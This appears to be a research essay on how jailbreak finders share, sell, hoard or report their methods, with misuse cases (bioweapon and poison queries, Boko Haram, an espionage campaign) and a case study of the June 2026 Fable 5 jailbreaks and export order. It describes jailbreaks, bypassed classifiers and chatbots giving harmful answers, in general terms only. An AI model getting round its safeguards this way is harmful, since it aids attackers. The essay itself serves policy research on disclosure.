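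These users mainly hid their identities and locations. Anthropic reports attempts to evade its filters, but none of the five projects clearly depended on a jailbreak. The filters did not block the smallpox-related application. They let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and the same expert research can lead to a medicine or a poison. The cases are therefore good evidence that people use chatbots covertly, but weak evidence that anyone keeps jailbreaks secret.

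Anthropic doesn't claim any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its suspicions. It also argues that skilled attackers hide their purpose, and that the people doing the research may not know what it is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive. Anthropic uses the five cases to argue that developers should retain some data and offer help with advanced biology only to vetted users, so it has a reason to present the cases as worrying.

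#### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a state-sponsored group. The operators jailbroke Claude by disguising the purpose of their work. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, repeats Anthropic's finding that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but adds that some researchers urge caution because there is little independent confirmation.

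This is the clearest of the four accounts of a malicious group using a jailbreak without publishing it. But by September 2026 Anthropic had seen every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, organise attacks in the same way, and free public tools reproduced much of the method. It is unclear how far later attackers copied the original group, invented the approach independently or learned it from publicity about the case.

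#### The questions to ChatGPT

Hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Pearl (2026) in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Most of the questions were about poisons. The Journal's unnamed sources said experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". The experts were judging the text, and laboratory trials show that much can go wrong between an accurate answer and a working result.

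OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers conversations to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. The Decoder notes that US law does not require it to report such conversations. The public learned of them from people with inside knowledge, about a year after they began.

Few of these users revealed why they were asking. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian summary of the Journal's article, mentions the man who got instructions for the poison ricin and then spoke of killing his parents. It also says that people asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and that nobody could tell whether they wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits. Some of the users who gave no reason may have been curious hobbyists like those who post harmless failures.

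#### Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members described using chatbots to plan attacks, design explosive devices and repair weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that they used jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts to get around safeguards.

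The Islamic State group, or ISIS, reportedly taught commanders to jailbreak chatbots. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* dates this training to 2023. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Boko Haram's factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people, and leaders restricted access within the group. Members therefore shared methods only with people they trusted. Juelich's report says similar training has probably reached other ISIS affiliates, but that is an inference from how ISIS is organised.

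Juelich could reach these people only because she had worked on the group for almost a decade. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her as saying that even then it took a lot of trust-building. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and accounts from 27 people can't establish how common a practice was. But their accounts are unusually good evidence of intent, which a developer has to guess from prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some of the former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

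How much the chatbots helped is less certain. In one reported case, fighters asked how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then practised on them and used them in an attack. Pearl says a good book on motocross would probably have helped them too.

### Do bans and arrests deter them?

The known cases suggest that losing an account is a small setback for an organised user. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya research, the platform's operator regained access within days. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A ban in such a case cuts off the thief but also interrupts the rightful owner's service.

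Arrest is a more serious threat, but someone has to tell the police, and the police have to be able to reach the user. OpenAI did not report the ChatGPT users, and many attackers operate from countries that won't hand them over. Well-organised groups, at least, probably stay silent more to keep a method working than because they fear punishment.

### Sold, shared and hoarded methods

Some malicious users share their methods with each other. The German broadcaster DW describes channels on the messaging app Telegram where extremists exchanged prompts and links to their conversations with chatbots, discussed how to get the answers they wanted and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The observations came from two researchers at Moonshot, which counters online threats and is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot.

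Sharing makes sense for these users even though a shared method stops working sooner. They gain status, attract followers or help a common cause, and they lose little by giving away a trick they can easily replace. Telegram channels are easier to watch than private conversations, so researchers are likely to see more of the easily replaced tricks than of the valuable ones.

People can sell access to a method without revealing it. The reseller in the smallpox-related case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The customers paid for access, and the reseller handled the disguise. Someone selling answers from a jailbroken model could likewise charge for each answer and keep the wording secret, but every customer would add to the traffic that might expose the method.

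A seller who hands over the jailbreak itself gives up more control, since the buyer can copy or resell it. The price has to make up for the uses the seller expects to lose. In the example with 100 expected uses, if the buyer plans to use the jailbreak 80 times, the seller is left with about 20 uses.

Some criminals sell only what a chatbot helped them make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a person with only basic coding skills who used AI to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and then sold it. The buyers got finished software, so they did not need a jailbreak. The sale shows that a market exists for the products of AI misuse, but it provides little evidence about the trade in jailbreaks.

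Criminals also advertise when publicity brings in money. An operator linked to ShinyHunters ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a web address that imitated the French national police, which Anthropic believes was a form of branding. Other members of the same network put stolen data on a public website to pressure a victim into paying. They kept the technical details of the theft to themselves, but were often careless about it. The card seller, for example, left one of his own servers and several access keys exposed.

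One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a finder can report one flaw for a reward and keep another for an attack, so a history of honest reports doesn't prove that someone has reported everything they found.

| What the finder does | Who can use the method | Main benefit to the finder | How outsiders might learn of it |
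|---|---|---|---|
| Hoards it | The finder | It lasts longest | The developer notices it, or an accomplice talks |
| Shares it within a group | Trusted members | The group can do more | Former members describe it, as in Juelich's interviews |
| Shares it in an open channel | Anyone in the channel | Status, or help for a cause | Researchers watch the channel |
| Sells access | The seller, on behalf of customers | Repeated payments | Customers leak it, or the developer notices the traffic |
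| Sells the method | The seller and every buyer | A payment for each copy | Investigators pose as buyers |

### Why the known cases can't give a rate

Public accounts of people who secretly use a working method cover only those who were detected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information, so someone who avoids all four doesn't appear in its reports. Heavy or careless users are more likely to appear than someone who asks two well-disguised questions and leaves.

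Developers also publish only some of the cases they detect. In its September report, Anthropic presents the most notable and novel activity it found and says these examples are not typical. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. Other developers may have seen similar activity and kept it private, as OpenAI did with the conversations that later reached the Journal.

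The number of cases a developer can report depends on how hard it looks. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

A larger dataset has the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cybersecurity between March 2025 and March 2026, but we can't tell from that count how many it missed. If it caught 90% of the accounts that broke those rules, about 92 escaped, compared with about 7,500 if it caught 10%. Even if we knew the true total, we wouldn't know how many of those users had a working jailbreak that they kept secret. A rise in bans the following year could also come from either more misuse or better detection.

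## Who does post jailbreaks publicly, and what do they leave out?

Some people publish jailbreaks as often as they can and gain from doing so. Their posts may contain nothing dangerous, because they can give a method without any harmful answers, or describe a harmful answer without explaining how to get it. These posts therefore don't necessarily contradict the claim that finders rarely post dangerous findings.

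### Jailbreakers who post for status or on principle

The best-known jailbreaker, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, often announces on X that he has broken a new model within a day or so of its release. He claimed to have jailbroken gpt-oss, a pair of models anyone can download, soon after OpenAI released them in August 2025. His post, which Dataconomy (2025) reproduced, consisted of a boast, a picture and a list of four subjects: an illegal drug, a petrol bomb, a nerve agent and malware. If the claim is true, the models answered questions they should have refused, but the list doesn't show that any of the answers would work.

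He is more open about methods and keeps a public collection of jailbreak prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. He has said in interviews that he dislikes being told he can't do something and wants people to see what the models are capable of. In June 2026 he made claims about Fable 5.

The gpt-oss post was probably less harmful than its list suggests. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a jailbreak mainly saves them effort. Before release, OpenAI also deliberately trained the larger model for misuse in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. If that was right, both the added chance of misuse and the possible harm were fairly low.

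Inie and colleagues interviewed their participants in the winter of 2022–23, so their study describes an earlier community and much weaker models. Besides fun and curiosity, participants mentioned the credit they got for a good post. One estimated that 100,000 people had seen ChatGPT's version of a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Another hoped someone would hire him to do this work. A third wanted to show people that OpenAI's chief executive did not have AI under control. Only one participant recalled any criticism for sharing jailbreaks.

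Hobbyists can earn credit and an audience for jailbreaks without publishing anything dangerous. Participants challenged themselves and their friends to make a model explain tax evasion, suggest crimes or give instructions for raising the dead.

### Security firms

Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security products for AI systems, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported the results in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, the attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The Next Web's summary leaves out the prompts, the answers, which models did best and worst, and what counted as a success.

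A patient attacker may succeed against even the model that failed 8% of the time, unless the developer bans them first. If each conversation has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 90% after 28 conversations.

Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. This conclusion is convenient for Cisco, which sells additional protection, just as Mindgard's Kimi report advertised Mindgard's testing, but it also agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's results. A firm like Cisco can impress customers with a success rate alone, so publishing the method would add some risk and bring little extra business.

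### Academics

Academics have more reason to publish the method, because other researchers need it to repeat the work. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety showed how anyone could get past the safeguards of the leading chatbots (Metz, The New York Times, 2023). They told the companies before publishing the method and the code, and argued that any dedicated team would have discovered the technique anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn researchers against relying on that argument, but the help chatbots could give in 2023 was much less dangerous than it is today.

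Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) describe a more cautious policy in *PrompTrend*. They collected 198 different jailbreak prompts from public forums between January and May 2025 and scored each one's risk from 0 to 100. If a prompt scored 80 or more, they would report it to the developer within 48 hours and wait 90 days before publishing it. No prompt scored that high, so the policy never delayed publication.

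### Journalists

In NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), reporters tried one jailbreak on several OpenAI models. It worked in 93% of tests on o4-mini, 49% on GPT-5-mini, and 243 of 250 tests on the two gpt-oss models. GPT-5, then the flagship, refused all 20 times, though 20 refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The latest major models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also refused.

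NBC published the success rates and the general subjects of the answers. It withheld the instructions and the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the flaw in several of the models. The reporters had already sent OpenAI their findings.

NBC also showed how a redacted story can give readers some evidence of uplift. It asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to read ten answers about biological weapons from the larger gpt-oss model. She found that individual steps often seemed correct, but that they seemed to come from different sources and would probably not work together. NBC collected hundreds of answers, and she read only ten from one model, so her review is weak evidence about the rest.

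The story still gave attackers some help by naming models to try. It is also unclear how much withholding the prompt helped. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* calls the prompt "publicly documented", but NBC wrote only that thousands of jailbreaks were public, not that its own was one of them. If the database is right, a determined reader could have found the prompt elsewhere.

### Four kinds of post

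What a reader can misuse depends on which parts of a finding the author publishes.

| Kind of post | Example | What a reader could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Method without dangerous output | A prompt that readers combine with their own question | The method, until the developer blocks it |
| Output already in textbooks | Instructions for picking a lock | Little that a search wouldn't find |
| Claim without proof | Cisco's success rates | The knowledge that the models can be broken |
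| Full method with dangerous output | No confirmed case for a weapon | The method until the fix, and the output afterwards too |

#### Method without dangerous output

The website Jailbreak Chat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, mainly published jailbreak methods without dangerous output. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users uploaded prompts that did nothing harmful until someone added a harmful request. Other users voted on whether the prompts worked, and the site listed the most popular first. Contestants in HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, usually had to make a model print "I have been PWNED", so they could prove that an attack worked without asking for anything dangerous.

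Posts that share a jailbreak prompt but not the model's answer were less dangerous when models knew less. A prompt from 2023 might have produced a muddled answer about a pathogen, but a similar prompt that works on a current model might produce a sound one. People who publish these prompts may not notice the increased danger, because the posts look much the same as before.

#### Output already in textbooks

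Fortune (2023) printed part of a chatbot's lockpicking lesson and described in general terms the jailbreak that produced it. *Textbook output* of this kind makes a good demonstration because it shows readers that the chatbot broke its rules while giving a burglar almost no extra help. But the same jailbreak might also work on more dangerous questions, so harmless output doesn't make the method safe to publish.

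#### Claim without proof

*Claims without proof* are the safest of the four for the public and the easiest for a company to dismiss. Futurism summarises a New York Times report in which experts described worrying chatbot answers about biological weapons. One researcher said an unnamed company had made a few of the changes he suggested, but that they weren't enough. Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy replied that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. Readers can't tell who is right without seeing the answers.

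Such claims can also sound more certain when others repeat them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that calls the chatbots' instructions "detailed and accurate", but the experts cited in the press had judged only the text.

#### How common are full posts?

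Nobody has counted how often people post a full jailbreak method along with the dangerous output. The existing collections of prompts don't provide a figure, because the people who compiled them did not check whether the chatbots' answers would work. *Do Anything Now* (2023) analyses 1,405 jailbreak prompts from that first year, written by 803 accounts. The prompts vary widely in purpose, and one group required the chatbot to swear in every sentence. The collection is now out of date because the models have changed and developers have blocked many of the prompts.

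In the more recent collection by Gasmi and colleagues, none of the 198 prompts scored above 47, and the high-risk category begins at 67. The researchers suggest that the most serious techniques probably stay in criminal forums or state programmes. The low scores may not mean that people withhold the most dangerous prompts, though, because each score averages three ratings, for potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity. A crude prompt could get the maximum of 100 for harm and still score just under 47 if it got 20 for each of the others.

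The paper's other figures are also hard to reconcile. About 2% of all attempts succeeded, yet it gives success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, apparently from a smaller set of tests. The researchers studied only public, English-language forums, so their suggestion about criminals is a guess about places they did not look.

People publish jailbreaks by the thousand, so "rarely" is clearly wrong for jailbreaks in general. It seems right for complete weapons findings, since no confirmed public example exists, but nobody has measured how often people publish them.

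### Publishing in protest

Some people who find jailbreaks would have preferred to report them privately, but publish because the private route failed or they found its terms unacceptable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect dissatisfied researchers to publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They say that many jailbreakers already post on X rather than accept the NDA attached to a bounty, though they give no numbers.

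Commenters on Hacker News objected that the GPT-5.5 bounty's NDA would silence participants, that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report findings. The second objection is the most serious for a tester with a real finding, because OpenAI could pay nothing and still hold the tester to the NDA.

In 2024, a hacker who calls himself Amadon got ChatGPT to give instructions for making explosives. He reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty and was told that model safety problems didn't qualify, according to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Hacked*. He then went to TechCrunch, which described his approach but held back some of the prompts and the instructions. GZERO Media reports that OpenAI did not comment on the story. Going through a news outlet helped Amadon complain publicly without releasing the whole finding.

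### When platforms remove posts

Anyone who wants to publish a jailbreak also needs somewhere to post it. On 18 December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). X was changing its terms at the same time to forbid jailbreaking. Eight months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described X as the usual place to publish jailbreaks, so the new terms evidently did not stop the practice.

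RoboRhythms' blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* attributes the forum's ban to Reddit's rule against interfering with the normal use of its site. That rule doesn't depend on how dangerous the information is, so the ban isn't evidence that the forum was full of weapons instructions. Closing a whole forum removes jokes and lockpicking lessons along with anything more dangerous.

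Removal may also move the discussion to places that are harder to observe. Gasmi and colleagues collected 43% of their prompts from Discord and 31% from Reddit, but they could watch only Discord's public chat servers. If Reddit's users moved to private ones, researchers would see fewer jailbreaks even if people shared just as many.

### Does open posting make developers act?

People who post openly argue that developers fix what the public can see, and there is some evidence for this. Inie and colleagues found that many of the techniques their participants demonstrated had stopped working by the time the study appeared, partly because the community shared them openly. *Do Anything Now* reports that an early family of prompts stopped spreading after October 2023 and suggests the companies' repeated fixes may have been the reason. NBC, by contrast, reported its findings privately, and several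 models still appeared vulnerable when it published.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that attackers can use a powerful jailbreak to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. A faster fix helps only if it makes up for the additional attackers. Total misuse before the fix is roughly

number of attackers × days until the fix

so posting reduces misuse only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers.

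For example, suppose ten people are misusing a jailbreak. If a private report gets it fixed in 30 days, the total misuse is 300 attacker-days. If a public post gets it fixed in two days but raises the number of attackers to 500, the total is 1,000, because the fix comes 15 times faster but there are 50 times as many attackers. If the post raised the number to only 100, the total would be 200, which is less than with the private report.

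Arora and colleagues found that publishing software vulnerabilities sped up patches by a factor of almost two and a half. If chatbot developers responded similarly, a post that tripled the number of attackers would still increase misuse. They may respond faster, since users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install.

The argument for posting is stronger when many criminals already know the method or the developer would never act on a private report. But it assumes that misuse ends once the developer fixes the flaw, which is false for weapons instructions.

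### How to measure posting rates by severity

A count of public posts can't show whether finders withhold their most dangerous findings. The posting rate is

findings posted ÷ findings made

and researchers usually see only the top of the fraction. In these two invented cases, the public sees exactly the same posts.

| Case | Mild findings made | Mild findings posted | Severe findings made | Severe findings posted | Severe posting rate |
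|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe findings are rare | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Finders withhold severe findings | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 3 | 3% |

In the first case, finders post severe findings as readily as mild ones. In the second, they post them a tenth as often.

Researchers could learn how many findings people make by recruiting several hundred active jailbreakers and asking them to record every success before deciding what to do with it. Specialists would grade each finding without knowing whether its finder had posted it. They should grade harm alone, because a score that includes popularity will make unposted findings look less severe. The researchers would follow each finding for a year and note whether the finder posted it in full, posted a redacted version, reported it or did nothing. They would have to check the forums often to catch posts before a platform removed them;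 Gasmi and colleagues checked every hour.

The study would need many severe findings. If participants made only ten such findings and posted three, the 95% interval for the posting rate would run from about 7% to 65%, too wide to show whether they tended to post or withhold them. With 100 findings and 30 posts, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%. The organisers would also need a secure way to store 100 dangerous findings, and legal protection for everyone who handled them.

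Volunteers for such a study would probably be more careful than other finders, and criminals wouldn't sign up. Developers could help fill this gap by searching their own records for successful jailbreaks, grading a random sample and checking which ones had appeared online. This search would miss well-disguised attacks and anything done with downloaded models, but the sample would include people who hadn't volunteered for research. Submissions to the biology bounties would be a poor substitute, because the NDAs would push the measured publication rate towards zero.

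## What did the public learn about the Fable 5 jailbreaks of June 2026?

Outsiders usually can't count the findings that nobody posts, but they learned of one involving Anthropic's Fable 5. In June 2026, a well-known hobbyist, a British government body and researchers at Amazon each claimed to have got past some of the model's safeguards. The hobbyist and the government body announced their results on X, while Amazon reported its results privately. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone about a day after Amazon's warning reached US officials.

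### The launch and two public claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. When they block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

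At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The testers included company staff and outside participants in a bug bounty. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put the total at thousands of hours, including work by the US government and the UK AI Security Institute.

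Pliny the Liberator, a prolific jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes his post on X, which listed subjects from cybersecurity to explosives. He also published screenshots and what he said were the model's hidden instructions.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had overcome the model's own reluctance, a known weakness of nearly all chatbots, but not the separate classifiers. It said that some of his examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Opus 4.8 may have written the examples that did not come from Fable 5, since it answers the requests that the classifiers block. Users get a notice when this happens, but a screenshot can leave it out, so Pliny's readers may not have been able to tell which model had answered. The hidden instructions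 matter less because Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

On 9 June, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, wrote on X that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Within a few hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for tasks in which the model takes several malicious steps with software tools. Davies did not describe the method. The team must have had the model before the public did, because this work took more than two days and he posted on launch day.

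His short post was more informative than Pliny's screenshots. It came from a government body with a reputation to lose, and in it he described how much expert effort the jailbreak had taken and what kind of task it worked on. He did not say how often "sometimes" was or how much the answers would help an attacker.

The post is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 12 June that nobody had told the company about a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Anthropic may have considered the institute's results minor, or may not have received the details yet.

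### How Amazon's report reached the government

On 30 June Anthropic confirmed that Amazon researchers had written the report behind the government's order. How the report reached the government is less certain, because most published accounts rely on unnamed sources. The fullest accounts are *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

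| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Before or on 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the jailbreak | Herrera and Nolan, without giving a date |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it to White House officials and then to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | Amazon and at least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources |
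| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export order | Anthropic, on the record |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |

The accounts differ on whether Amazon set out to warn the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised the matter during a call already scheduled on another subject, and that the officials told him to take it to Bessent. Axios describes Amazon calling officials to share its report, which could also be true. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. It is also unclear whether the five other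 companies had findings of their own. On 12 June, Anthropic believed that the government had received one jailbreak.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a shutdown could hurt Amazon too. This makes it less likely that Jassy was simply trying to damage Anthropic, but it doesn't show what he expected to happen.

### The order and the government's reasons

The order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its statement that night, it objected that a general rule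 of recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

Bloomberg published the confidential letter on 16 June, but the public still did not learn what the government thought the jailbreak could do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay also argues that using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as an export, since the user never receives the model itself. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

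David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's science and technology council, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government had then acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He denied any link with the company's earlier disputes with the administration, which included a lawsuit over military use of its models.

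An unnamed source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously. Anthropic's side says the 1 pm call included no details of the threat. Sacks may be right that Amodei refused to withdraw the model, but a repair within 90 minutes was probably unrealistic. Anthropic announced its repair 18 days later.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, defended the order before a House of Representatives committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that had earlier reported security flaws to OpenAI. He also said that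 other departments did not have to review the order.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, according to Herrera and Nolan. The news outlet Semafor cited an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding may have sped up a decision that some officials already wanted.

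On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Anthropic, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, and Mythos 5 returned in stages.

### How serious was Amazon's finding?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the results as a few simple, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. More worryingly, it disclosed on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight could do it. If so, the jailbreak belongs at the bottom of the company's draft severity scale.

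Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. It says Amazon's technique got some of these harmless requests answered but did not give access to the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous.

Katie Moussouris, the critic of bounty NDAs, supports this view. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the unpublished paper. She reports that the researchers used published flaws and others they had planted themselves, and she calls the results routine defensive work. Her support is a little weaker because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

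Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter against the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They argued that other models could do the same work. They are well placed to judge what those models can do, but Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their signatures add little to her assessment of the jailbreak itself.

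Sacks rejected the claim that the jailbreak was minor because he regarded the model behind the safeguards as a cyberweapon. An unnamed official told Axios that the government saw no similar threat in other models because none had surpassed Mythos. Anthropic seems to have judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, and the officials by what else it might produce.

Anthropic's tests on weaker models don't fully answer that worry. They show that Amazon's results gave an attacker little or nothing new, but not what the same technique could get from Fable 5 on a much harder problem. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique capability, but it gives test results only for the flaws in Amazon's report. The government has not published any competing results. Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the place for such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers there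 tested the new safeguards and the old ones that Amazon got past, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she was at least partly right. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the fix mainly changed which model finds the flaws.

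### The three findings compared

| | Pliny | UK AI Security Institute | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the finder posted | A claim, screenshots and alleged hidden instructions | A claim of progress and the time it took | Nothing |
| What stayed private | Apparently the complete conversations | The method and the answers | The paper, which Anthropic, US officials and Moussouris saw |
| Who acted on it | Anthropic investigated and disputed it | No known public response | The US government restricted both models; Anthropic added a classifier |
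| The finder's view | He had "liberated" the model | Malicious answers, but not yet a universal jailbreak | Information that could help a cyberattack, according to press accounts of Jassy's call |
| Anthropic's view | Not a jailbreak of its main safeguards | No universal jailbreak found; no specific verdict known | Minor, with no unique capability exposed |
| The US government's view | None on record | None on record | Serious, according to Sacks |

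SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had called the UK finding minor, but Anthropic's own statements use that description for the report behind the order.

According to most press accounts, the government acted on a report the public had never seen. But CyberScoop wrote that a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 had reportedly alarmed officials too. It does not name the researcher, but the description fits Pliny. A public post may therefore have contributed to the order, even though Anthropic considered its contents harmless.

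### What could an outsider have concluded on 11 June?

On 11 June the public knew about Anthropic's testing, Pliny's claim, Davies' post and the UK AI Security Institute's earlier record of breaking every system it tested. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that experts could already get some malicious answers from Fable 5, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, as Anthropic also expected.

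The same outsider couldn't have known that Amazon had a report, or that Jassy was discussing it with the Treasury Secretary that day. They would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of further posts that nobody had found anything else, and probably also wrong to assume that a hidden finding must be worse than the public ones. From the published descriptions, the institute's jailbreak sounds more serious than Amazon's, because it produced malicious answers and sometimes malicious actions. Yet it had no visible consequences, while Amazon's report led to two models being taken offline.

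The shutdown was also a poor guide to the severity of what Amazon had found, because the government acted partly because Jassy had access to senior officials and because it distrusted Anthropic and feared the underlying model. On the morning of 13 June, a reader who knew only that the government had acted overnight might have guessed that the finding was catastrophic.

### Are finders now more willing to report?

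Nobody has published figures on reporting before and after June, so any answer has to rest on incentives, and these point both ways.

Anthropic has made reporting easier by opening a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promising a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Other developers have also seen that a company can lose its product within hours if officials think it has dismissed a report. That should make them answer faster, at least when the finder might know someone in government. A hobbyist with the same finding would not have had a scheduled call with the White House, so the episode is weak evidence of how companies will treat people without such connections.

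Finders also have new reasons to hesitate before reporting a flaw privately. Amazon's report led to a shutdown that left a very large number of users without a tool that some of them needed for defence. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE. A finder who wants a flaw fixed may not want to cause a shutdown, especially if the flaw is minor. The decision rule for posting assumes that a private report does no damage itself, but a report that triggers a shutdown can do a lot of damage even if the method never leaks.

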